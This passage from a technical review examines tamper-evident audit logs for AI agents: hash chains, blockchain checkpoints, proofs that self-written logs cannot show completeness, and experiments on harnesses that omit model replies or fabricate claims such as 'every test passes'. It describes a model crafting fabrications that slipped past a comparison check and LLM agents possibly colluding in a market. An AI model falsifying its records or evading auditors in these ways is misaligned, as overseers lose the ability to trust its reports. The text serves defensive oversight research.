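Bindschaedler and colleagues combined a chain, Merkle trees and outside checkpoints in one recorder. It writes a record for each tool call, covering the policy check, any human approval and the effect, and links the records in a chain. After every 100 events it builds a Merkle tree and computes

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

where *M*ₜ is the root of the new tree and *R*ₜ₋₁ is the result for the previous batch. The recorder then publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. A missing batch would leave a gap, because the next result depends on it.

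The researchers attacked a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions and added the protections one at a time. A "fork" in the table is a second version of the log that departs from the first. The table gives the percentage of attacks the verifier detected.

| Attack | Plain log | Chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
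| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With only a chain, the verifier detected 90% of changes because it missed those to the last event, which has no successor and was one of the ten positions tested. This is not a general detection rate, since an attacker who edited one event at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the last one.

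The perfect scores for trees without a blockchain hold only if the attacker leaves the stored digests unchanged. An attacker who controlled the machine could rebuild both the trees and the chain, creating a consistent false history much like the undetected forks. The test log consisted of exactly 100 full batches, so every event was in a tree. In a running log, up to 99 recent events would not yet be in one.

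### When a blockchain helps

An operator can keep checkpoints in several places, which differ mainly in whom an auditor has to trust.

| Where the checkpoint is | What the auditor relies on | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's write-once storage | The operator | Internal audits |
| An auditor, regulator or time-stamping service | That party | Parties that chose it in advance |
| A public transparency log | The log's operator, and people who compare roots | Groups that already use the same log |
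| A public blockchain | The blockchain staying available and unaltered | Disputes with no agreed neutral party |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worth using in the last of these cases. Suppose one company's agent passes a task to another company's, and the result causes damage. If the companies never agreed on a neutral party, each may distrust the other's records and any checkpoint the other arranged. A public blockchain gives them a checkpoint that neither controls. Where the parties have already agreed on an auditor, the researchers think a transparency log or time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

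Even with a blockchain, a verifier has to know which account belongs to the recorder, so the operator must announce it in advance through another channel. The blockchain holds only digests, so if the operator loses or withholds the log, the checkpoint shows that a log existed but not what it contained. Brömme adds that when several agents publish at once, the order on the blockchain may reflect network delays instead of the order of events, so the entries need their own sequence numbers.

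The case for a blockchain so far rests on an argument about trust, because Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test their recorder against signed digests or a time-stamping service. Brömme also chooses a blockchain but accepts that time-stamping services and transparency logs could do the same job under different assumptions.

In the market system, a blockchain would add little. If a private operator ran the Controller, a competition authority could receive the checkpoints directly. If the authority ran it, the firms would need protection against changes it might make to the log. Including the log's latest digest in each round's notice would give both firms checkpoints that the authority couldn't change.

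### What tamper evidence costs

Published timings for tamper-evident systems range from less than a microsecond, in *Governed MCP* (2026), to several milliseconds, for Aegis. *Governed MCP* describes controls on tool calls inside an operating system, while Aegis is a gateway built by some of the researchers behind *Auditable Agents*. The timings differ by a factor of more than 11,000, mainly because they cover different amounts of work.

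| Source | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | 0.73 µs | Writing one chained record |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 µs | Formatting, chaining and batching one event |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | 174 µs | All checks on a request with one tool call, mostly of signatures |
| Zhang | Under 1.3 ms | Handling one action in PunkGo |
| Nian and colleagues | 8.3 ms | Intercepting a tool call and checking it against policy in Aegis |

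Aegis signs and chains its records, but its 8.3-millisecond interception also includes a network request, a risk scan and the policy check, so logging accounts for only part of that time. According to Nian and colleagues, a typical call to a language model takes 1 to 30 seconds, so the whole interception adds less than 1% to the time most agent steps take.

The 48 microseconds are likewise the total time for an event, including plain logging, which took 20 microseconds in the same test. The protections therefore added about 27 microseconds. In a replay of 38 events from real coding agents, they added about 14. Records grew from 272 to 512 bytes. Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction, though a production system could send it in the background.

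The price of anchoring depends on how often the operator publishes a checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation for 100 transactions on a test network and estimated what 100,000 events would cost at assumed prices. The table compares Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a "layer 2" network, a cheaper system built on top of it. The exposed period is based on a rate of one event per second.

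| Events per checkpoint | Longest exposed period | Ethereum | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

A governance log usually has far fewer entries than a log of every tool call. The market system's Controller took or refused 986 measures across all 90 governed runs. Anchoring each separately would cost about $6,800 on Ethereum or $2.26 on the layer 2 network, while emailing the digests to an auditor would cost almost nothing.

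## Can an auditor trust what a log says and know what it leaves out?

Checkpoints protect a log's integrity by exposing later changes, but they can't show whether every relevant event has an entry or whether the entries were true when written. Financial auditors already test these two properties separately. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows the distinction from ISA 315, an international auditing standard that separates "occurrence" (the recorded events happened) from "completeness" (the record includes every event).

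Suppose the governance log has no entry for Firm 2 after round 11. Every digest would match whether the Oracle opened no further case or opened one and somebody dropped the entry before the log's next digest went to the auditor.

### Two histories behind one log

Zhao's example is a company whose agent emails documents to outsiders. A person must approve each email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and a separate authorisation server records the approvals. The agent's log lists two emails, *a* and *b*, both approved. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent *c* without approval, and its log omits *c*. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same two entries in both histories.

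Zhao turns this into a proof, with these assumptions:

- The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records. It may leave out an action but never invents one.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge that record.
- The auditor's decision rule uses only the records. It is "sound" if it answers "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Otherwise it answers "undecidable".

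Lemma 1 concerns two histories that leave identical records, where the claim is true in one and false in the other because of a violation. Since the records are identical, the rule must give the same answer for both. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of the histories, so a sound rule must answer "undecidable".

Corollary 1 applies this to any log that only the audited party writes. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another with one added violation that the audited party omits from the log. The records are the same in both histories, but the claim is false in the second, so by Lemma 1 the answer is "undecidable". If the claim is false in the actual history, "supported" would be wrong anyway. A sound rule can therefore never certify compliance from the audited party's records alone. An independent record doesn't help if a violation could leave it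 unchanged too.

Corollary 3 shows that cryptography cannot fix this. The missing email does not change the signed entries or any checkpoint computed from them, so the signatures, hash chain and checkpoint verify in both histories.

The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is generous to the operator. If that party could invent entries, even more histories could have produced the same log, and certification would be no easier.

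Proving a breach takes less evidence than supporting the claim. Suppose the gateway's record shows that the agent sent *c*, and the authorisation server's log is complete but contains no approval for it. The claim is then false, whatever else the agent did. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence about every email, including any that the agent's log omits.

The proof gives only necessary conditions, so a gateway's record isn't enough if some emails can reach outsiders by another route. It also requires a rule that never errs, while financial auditors accept a small risk of error and draw conclusions from samples. Zhao doesn't cover sampling. An auditor who asked a random sample of recipients what they had received could estimate how often the log omits an email, but that evidence would also come from outside the log.

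An independent record may reveal a gap in a log but not its cause. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao classifies the fourth email as "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender.

### Losses that a valid chain doesn't reveal

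Entries can also disappear by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a gate that rules on each tool call and adds its decision to a hash chain in a database. In one setting, the database confirmed each write before saving it to disk. Shaw crashed it five times, and the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified because the missing entries were the newest. Shaw found the losses only by comparing the chain with the clients' own records.

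The gate normally follows a stricter rule. It saves each decision to disk before sending it to the client, and doesn't send any decision it can't save. Shaw ran this version 70 times, 65 of them with a fault such as a crash, a full disk or a broken network connection. The chain contained all 125,112 decisions that clients received.

The opposite mismatch did occur in 287 cases, where the chain held a decision that never reached the client. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client software's two-second timeout. An entry that reads "allow" therefore doesn't prove that the action took place. Similarly, in the market system, an entry for a $560 fine wouldn't prove that anyone deducted the money.

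The stricter rule limits speed because entries in one chain must wait for each other. On Shaw's laptop, one chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second while keeping 99% of responses within half a second. That is far more than the market system's Controller needs. Shaw assumes an honest operator and a gate that every action passes through, so the results apply to accidents, not concealment.

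A log operator can withhold entries from an auditor even when the log itself is complete. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes that the recipient of an agent's action should sign a receipt for it, gives the example of an operator that returns ten receipts when twenty exist. All ten pass every cryptographic check. To detect the omission, the auditor can download the whole log and search it, which takes a lot of resources, or query several independent logs that should all hold the same receipts.

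### What harnesses leave out of their own records

In most agent systems, only the harness writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen open-source agent frameworks, mostly for coding, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen didn't have even that. A language model made these judgments from the source code and had to cite a file and line for each. A second model, from another company, also found no framework that met the standard.

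The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool, and made aider write false records to test whether the chain would help detect them. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph claiming that every test had passed, which the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs because aider computed it over the false records.

Another harness, the widely used research tool SWE-agent, lost tool calls from its records without any interference. In 28 runs of the unmodified software with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had rejected at least 35 of these because it couldn't accept their format. It reported the rejections to the model but saved neither the calls nor the rejections. The records contained nothing false and looked complete.

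Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an independent record and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Of these, 31 came from SWE-agent, which dropped refusals in ordinary use, although a governance log is supposed to keep them. An auditor would have found no sign of the problem in SWE-agent's records.

### How much a careful reader can detect

Dai and colleagues also tested whether readers could detect false records without outside help. They had five harnesses carry out fourteen coding tasks, then gave the records to three language models. The models also received the failing test's output from before the run and the code changes from after it, neither of which came from the harness.

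With the records, the models correctly named the fault in the code in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. To test whether readers could spot tampering, the researchers took 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in each. The table shows how often each reader judged a record to be altered. The human figures are majority verdicts from groups of three.

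| Reader | Altered records | Unaltered records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also raised by far the most false alarms. Claude, which had also driven the runs, caught only half of the alterations but rarely flagged an unaltered record. These rates apply to careful tampering, since the researchers had refined the alterations until a model comparing both versions side by side couldn't reliably pick out the altered one.

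Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly about the 14 aider records with a missing reply, Claude judged 7 unfaithful and DeepSeek judged 8. But Claude also judged 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and DeepSeek 11 of 14, so neither could tell records with omissions from honest ones. Claude flagged the invented paragraph in all 14 records that contained it. DeepSeek flagged it in 11, which is weak evidence that it can detect inventions because it rejected just as many honest records.

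The models also overestimated how much of their evidence had outside support. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. Gemini marked about 96% of them this way, but the true share was 41%. The other two models overstated their shares by 18 and 46 percentage points. An auditor who uses a model to read logs shouldn't rely on it to judge which parts of the log have outside support.

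A second automated reader may not help much. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that if two agents run on the same underlying model, their agreement counts as one opinion. In the worst case of its formal model, an internal audit that uses the audited agent's model family and the provider's own logs finds nothing.

### Comparing two records in both directions

What did work was a second record. Every harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so Dai and colleagues placed recording software outside the harness at both points. At the model boundary, it saves each request and reply. At the environment boundary, it saves each process that starts and each file that changes. A program then compares this independent record with the harness's own, item by item:

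| Item | Independent record | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model proposes a code change | Present | Present | Match |
| Model replies that it is unsure | Present | Absent | Omission |
| "Every test passes" | Absent | Present | Fabrication |

An auditor can find omissions by searching the harness's record for each item in the independent record. To find additions and changed text, the auditor does the reverse and searches the independent record for each item in the harness's record. Both checks are necessary. In the 28 falsified aider runs, the first check found all 14 missing replies and the second found all 14 invented paragraphs, but neither found the other kind of falsification.

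The next table gives the results when the program received one record at a time, as an auditor would. The last column covers only the reverse check.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with DeepSeek, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

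The first test produced false alarms because harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes to or from the model, and the rules need exemptions for it. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the reverse check flagged 37 honest records, about a third. After reading those records, the researchers added exemptions that cut the number to 1, but rules adjusted to the test data can't give a fair false-alarm rate.

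For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers therefore fixed every rule and exemption before any record existed, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 honest records. The search for omissions reported missing items in 15 of them, and these were real gaps left by the calls that SWE-agent had dropped. The rules were still strict enough to catch mismatches. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the independent record of a different run, the reverse check flagged all 199.

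The result for the last two harnesses is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers' registered scoring program couldn't read one harness's database properly and would have given 47 of 56. They corrected this after seeing the result.

To set a harder test than random alterations, the researchers gave a language model the comparison rules and the independent record, and asked it to add fabrications that would pass the check. The original check caught 65 of 100 attempts. The other 35 all exploited the same gap, which the researchers closed with a one-line change. In a second round, the repaired check caught all 50 attempts but also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness. Published comparison rules therefore need adversarial testing, as published penalty thresholds do.

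The model readers named the fault about as often with the independent record as without it, and slightly less often in some runs. The measured gains came from the mechanical comparison. Dai and colleagues didn't ask the models to look for alterations using both records, so a model might still do better at that task.

### Why both boundaries matter

A record of the model's traffic shows what the harness sent the model, which may be false. To test this, Dai and colleagues built a harness that reported failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The traffic record then contained the same false result as the harness's record.

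The recorder at the environment boundary had saved the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. The exit code exposed the false report in all 11 runs where the harness hid a failure, and it raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. But exit codes and file changes can't show that a reply from the model is missing, so an auditor also needs a record of the model's traffic.

This arrangement protects against a harness that misreports what it did, but not against a dishonest operator, who runs the recording software and could rewrite what it saves. When the operator is the audited party, someone else has to hold the second record, possibly the model provider. In the main GPT-5.5 test, the provider's stored copies matched the independent record exactly for all 708 calls. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though all of those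 matched. A provider's copies don't cover what happened on the operator's computer, and they aren't independent when an AI company runs agents on its own models.

The evidence also comes from only five coding harnesses, fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each and a single operator. Nobody has yet run the comparison on a governance log. The overhead seems manageable. Passing the model's traffic through the recorder added about a millisecond per call, and the independent record took 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked.

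### PeerReview, a precedent from 2007

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) addressed a similar problem much earlier, for distributed systems of computers whose owners don't trust each other. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. When computer A sends B a message, it attaches a signed digest of its log, including the entry for that message. B logs the message and returns a signed digest of its own log. Each computer then holds a signed commitment to the other's log that the other can't take back.

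Other computers, acting as witnesses, collect these digests, request A's full log and check that it matches all of them. If A deletes the entry, the log no longer matches the digest that B holds. If A keeps one log for B and another for C, the digests won't fit into a single chain. The witnesses also run a reference copy of A's program on the logged inputs and compare the outputs.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, if a fault affects a correct computer, the correct computers eventually expose a faulty one or suspect it permanently. Second, no correct computer is ever exposed or permanently suspected, so an honest party can always clear itself. *AUDITA* (2026) extends the second guarantee to responsibility for harm in multi-agent systems. It also notes that a draft internet standard for agents' audit records still assumes a single writer.

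PeerReview's guarantees require that, for each computer, either it or at least one of its witnesses is honest, and that the programs are deterministic. The Oracle and the Controller meet the second condition more easily than a language model does. PeerReview also can't verify information from the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log could be complete and consistent, so exposing the error would take readings from other stations or a satellite image.

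### Who could check the market system's log?

In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the researchers' own software ran the market, the harnesses, the Oracle and the Controller. That is reasonable for a simulation, but it means that no outside party wrote a second account of the market or the penalties. The model providers may have kept copies of the prompts, which contained recent market history and the notices. In a real market, different parties could hold different parts of an independent record:

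| Part of the record | Possible independent holder | What a comparison could find |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and prices | Buyers or payment companies | False or missing market figures |
| The Oracle's cases | An auditor who runs a second copy of the Oracle | Cases that the log omits or invents |
| Fines, warnings and suspensions | The firms, from their notices and accounts | Penalties missing from the log, or logged but never applied |
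| Refused requests | A separate party that receives each request before the Controller does | Refusals missing from the log |

The market figures are the first thing to check, because the Oracle's cases depend on them. Each firm receives the market history every round and could keep a copy, but firms that are dividing the market might both prefer false figures that hide the arrangement. Like the weather station's readings, the figures need an outside check. Buyers are better placed to provide one because they know what they bought and what they paid.

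With reliable figures, an auditor could settle the question about Firm 2 by running the version of the Oracle named in the manifest on the figures for rounds 12 to 25. If the Oracle opens no case against the firm, the log correctly shows no new cases. If it opens one, the log should contain either a penalty or a refusal, and a missing entry would be evidence of an omission.

Firms are useful witnesses to penalties because they have a reason to object to fines they don't owe. A firm could keep the digest in each notice as a checkpoint. It could also return a signed receipt, as in PeerReview, so that it couldn't later deny receiving the notice. Firms have less reason to report a penalty that the Controller wrongly failed to impose, so the auditor would still need the second Oracle.

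Refusals are the hardest part to check because a refusal does not change a firm's standing, so the firm's notices and accounts contain nothing to compare with the log. Refusals made up about a quarter of what the Controller recorded. To create an independent record, the policy program would have to send each request to an outside party as well as to the Controller. Both programs are part of the same software in the published design, so an operator would have to separate them or let the outside party run the policy program.

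When an institution uses AI agents to make decisions, the people affected often have their own records, which can be checked against the agent's log. A pensions office could compare its agent's log with a mailroom register kept by another department, and an auditor could ask a sample of pensioners for the letters they sent and received. A letter with no matching log entry would reveal an omission, and an entry for a reply that nobody received would cast doubt on the log.

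## Can a decision be reproduced from its manifest and log?

The fine on Firm 2 is easier to reproduce than the quantities that led to it, because a language model chose the quantities. "Reproducing a decision" can mean any of four tasks, and the manifest and log help with some more than others.

| Task | What it needs | What the manifest and log supply |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm which rules were in force | The manifest, and a digest of it from a trusted source | Both, if an outside party holds a checkpoint |
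| Recompute the institution's decisions | The rules, the evidence and the program that applied them | The rules, the program's version number and the decisions to compare, but not the market history or the program |
| Rerun the agents | The same models, prompts, settings and computing conditions | Little beyond the firms' notices |
| Reproduce an experiment's average result | The experiment's code, comparable models and many new runs | The rules for the governed runs |

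Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe enforcement in their market as reproducible from the manifest and the matching version of its interpreter, but an auditor also needs the market history.

### Confirming which rules were in force

These two files contain the same rules in a different order:

```json
{"fine_rates": [0.35, 0.75, 1.00], "minimum_fine": 200}
```

```json
{"minimum_fine": 200, "fine_rates": [0.35, 0.75, 1.00]}
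```

A program that looks up the minimum fine gets $200 from either file, because the order of named fields has no meaning in JSON. But the files' bytes differ, so their byte-level digests differ too. To compute the semantic digest, a program first rewrites each file in a standard form, for example with the field names in alphabetical order, and then hashes the result. Both files produce the same text and so the same digest (the digests below are made up).

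| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-level digest | 5d0e | b8f3 |
| Semantic digest | 72ac | 72ac |

An auditor can use the semantic digest to check whether two runs had the same rules, and the byte-level digest to check whether a file is the exact one the operator issued.

The standard form must preserve differences in meaning but should remove other differences. The first of the three fine rates, 35%, applies to the lowest level, so a program that sorted the rates from highest to lowest would change the first fine to 100% of profits. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a gate for agents' actions, tests for several differences that should be removed, such as writing "prod" for "production" or leaving out a setting that has its default value. The market manifest avoids the problem with defaults by writing them all out. An auditor still needs the exact rules for the standard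 form to get the same digest.

In the published outline, the market manifest also contains both digests. Inserting the byte-level digest changes the file's bytes and therefore its digest. The program presumably omits that field or leaves it blank when it computes the digest, and an auditor has to know which it does to recompute the digest.

If a decision loses its link to its evidence, the decision itself may not change, so the loss may go unnoticed until an audit. When Wang removed the integrity layer from the action certificates described earlier, the software still made the same choices to allow, review or block each action, but the proofs were no longer stable.

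If two manifests have different semantic digests, an auditor can compare them line by line to see what changed (field names invented):

```diff
  "recovery_gates": {
-   "max_hhi": 0.65
+   "max_hhi": 0.70
  }
```

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want to trace differences in results to visible changes like this one rather than to changes in enforcement code. This works only if the interpreter stays the same. If a new version of the Oracle flags collusion sooner, and its thresholds are in its code, the comparison will show only a new version number.

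### Recomputing the institution's decisions

A replay of Firm 2's fines would need six inputs:

| Input | Why it matters | Where the market system keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Market history | The Oracle's cases and the firms' profits depend on it | Files outside the log |
| Manifest | It sets the permitted moves and the fines | A separate file that matches the digest in the log |
| Interpreter | Another version may apply the same field differently | The manifest has the version number but not the program |
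| Case order | The order can change the result | A contract in the manifest |
| Timing rules | They determine when a penalty starts and ends | A contract in the manifest |
| Random draws | They can change how long a measure lasts | The timing contract covers them, but the outline shows no recorded values |

Order matters when, for example, Firm 2 is already on the 100% rate and the Controller has to process a new case and a credit in the same round. If the case comes first, the rate can't go any higher, and the credit then lowers it to 75%. If the credit comes first, the rate falls to 75% and the case raises it back to 100%. On a profit of $1,600, the order changes the fine by $400.

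The manifest's term for the source of the random draws is "jitter", which usually means a small random change to a delay. If a suspension could last four, five or six rounds, an auditor would need either the number the program drew or the seed, the starting value from which a random-number generator produces its whole sequence.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) measured how often missing random draws keep a replay from matching the original run. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without asking a model for new code. With the declared settings restored, 42 replays matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the 26 extra matches depended on printed output; on database changes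 and test results alone, the gap was only about four runs.

*Faramesh* proposes a compact log entry for replay, containing a sequence number, the decision, the time, the policy version, the digest of the previous entry, and digests of the action and of the system's state. *Faramesh* says this entry is enough to replay a decision without outside data, but the original data can't be recovered from a digest, so the operator must also keep the action, the policy and the state.

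*Faramesh* more usefully suggests that the deciding program should not look anything up over the network while it decides. The system first adds outside facts, such as a person's approval, to the recorded state, and the program then applies the policy to that state. A replay can use the recorded approval without asking the person again.

Rounding can still cause a mismatch. In the number format most programs use, 0.1 + 0.2 equals slightly more than 0.3. A concentration reading exactly at a limit could therefore pass in one version of the interpreter and fail in another, unless the rules specify how to round.

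### Why a language model's answer can change

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the software will pick the same token again if the model, its input, the selection settings, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical computation are all the same. If an operator sets the "temperature" to 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

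In practice, a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the open model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when it was prompted 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

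Rounding makes the total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has the same result. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes because this makes better use of the chip. This slightly changes the probabilities, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

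*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this numerical variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that close decisions are the hardest to reproduce, and they are probably also the ones people are most likely to dispute.

Thinking Machines Lab used the same order of additions for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the total time from 26 to 42 seconds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative called LLM-42, which checks and redoes computations only for requests that need repeatable answers. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of such requests, so it could suit an operator that must audit only a small part of its traffic.

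### Repeated assessments of medical devices

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested repeatability in work that institutions use models for. The models drafted judgments for a human expert on whether public documents on blood glucose meters met a given requirement. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments (seven models, each through two services), five times a day on two days. Every deployment's output varied between repeats of at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one label, such as "Satisfied".

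In one case, a study had to include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. In its two definite answers, it cited different studies from the same document.

The table shows how many of the 70 prompts got differing results within one day, for a selection of deployments.

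| Model and service | Label | Cited passages | Any part of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who compared only labels would miss many of the changes in evidence. Naming the model isn't enough either, since Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved differently through two services. A one-day test can also miss changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels throughout the first day, but by the second day at least one label had changed through each of Google's two services.

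Operators often couldn't use a temperature of 0. Eight deployments rejected the setting, and Google's four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it.

Suzuki's own server returned identical output for all 700 requests, using a fixed order of additions like the one Thinking Machines Lab introduced. Without the fixed order, and with eight clients sending requests at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label varied on 5. Even with the fixed order, the output changed with the type of graphics chip and some server settings, so an operator has to record those too. Suzuki measured only consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

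*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) is more optimistic, citing research in which over 98% of tokens matched when a model regenerated an answer with fixed settings. It proposes that agents commit to "full", "statistical" or no reproducibility. But at a 98% match, 20 tokens of a 1,000-token answer would still differ, and the verdict could be among them. The paper's statistical test for prose is also very weak. An answer passes if at least 10% of its characters match the original, but answers from different providers' models matched at 11.4% on average, so a substitute model could pass as the original.

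Sometimes the input changes without the user knowing. *Dating the Model* (2026) examines the current date that some systems insert into a model's hidden instructions. A record of only the user's visible prompt would omit this date. When the researchers kept the date fixed, the model returned identical outputs across repeated runs.

### Replaying an agent from its recorded answers

An operator can replay a decision without asking the model again by storing its answers. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that saves each request to a model or tool with the response. During replay, the software computes each request's digest and returns the saved response if the digest matches a saved one. A strict mode also exposes hidden inputs. For example, if part of the agent reads the computer's clock, the replay fails and identifies the event responsible.

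A successful strict replay shows that the software around the model takes the same steps when it receives the same answers. *The Log is the Agent* treats this as proof that the run is reproducible, but a replay doesn't show that the model would give those answers again, or that it gave them in the first place. To verify the original answers, an auditor needs an independent record of the model's traffic.

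*PACE* (2026), a system for controlling agents' tool calls, distinguishes between these claims. Its replay uses stored model outputs and succeeds only if every deterministic field matches. It classifies new calls to the model as a "non-deterministic replication". Its manifest also records more than the market system's published outline shows, including the model revision, the exact code version, a digest of the software environment and the seed.

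Replay is harder with several agents because their messages can arrive in a different order. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) therefore requires a record of every scheduling decision as well as every outside input. The code and settings must stay fixed, and the software must respond the same way to the same inputs. The replay program must check both the request and its position in the sequence before it returns a saved answer.

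The auditor also has to decide what counts as a match. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to escalate a suspicious transaction. Two runs may reach the same decision after different lookups. The difference may be harmless if only the order of two independent lookups changed, but a run that never looked up the customer relied on less information. The framework therefore compares the decision, the set of tools used and their order separately.

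### When the provider retires the model

Researchers can no longer fully rerun the firms in the market experiment. According to *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, xAI retired both versions of Grok 4 Fast on that date. Requests using the old names still work, but xAI redirects them to Grok 4.3. A researcher who reran the original code could therefore get results from a different model without seeing an error message.

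Grok-4 Fast ran at least one firm in three of the study's six configurations. Google Cloud's *model versions* page lists October 16, 2026 as the earliest retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and requests for a retired model there typically return an error. If neither model were available, only the configuration with GPT-5 Mini running both firms could be rerun. An operator that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy, but it also needs suitable hardware to get the same output.

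The average result can be reproduced even if individual answers differ. If nothing had changed, 90 new Ungoverned runs would probably have a mean tier between about 2.8 and 3.4, and 90 new Institutional runs between about 1.6 and 2.1. These ranges are based on the spread of the original results and assume that the runs are independent. If newer models produced a mean outside these ranges, that wouldn't show that the original result was wrong, because those models might respond differently to fines.

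### Replaying the log under changed rules

An auditor can also replay recorded evidence under different rules to see which decisions would change. Suppose a fined firm's market has concentration (HHI) readings of 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71 in three consecutive rounds. For simplicity, a round counts as clean if the reading is at or below the recovery limit. Two clean rounds in a row earn a credit, as in the market manifest.

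| Round | HHI | Limit of 0.65 | Limit of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | Clean (1 in a row) | Clean (1 in a row) |
| 21 | 0.68 | Not clean | Clean (2 in a row), earns a credit |
| 22 | 0.71 | Not clean | Not clean |

The firm earns a credit only when the limit is 0.70. The calculation needs no language model, and an auditor could repeat it for every firm and every run.

It doesn't show what would have happened if the limit had really been 0.70. After round 20, both limits give the same count of clean rounds, so the firm's notice would have been the same and the 0.68 reading is still valid evidence. After round 21, the firm was told it had no clean rounds, but under the 0.70 limit it would have had a credit. It might then have continued to diversify, or gone back to specialising because it could afford another fine. The 0.71 reading came after the firm was told it had no clean rounds,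 so it isn't valid evidence of what the firm would have done with a credit.

The replay is therefore reliable up to the first decision that changes what the agents see, provided the firms did not know the limit. If they had read the manifest, a limit of 0.70 might have changed their behaviour from the first round.

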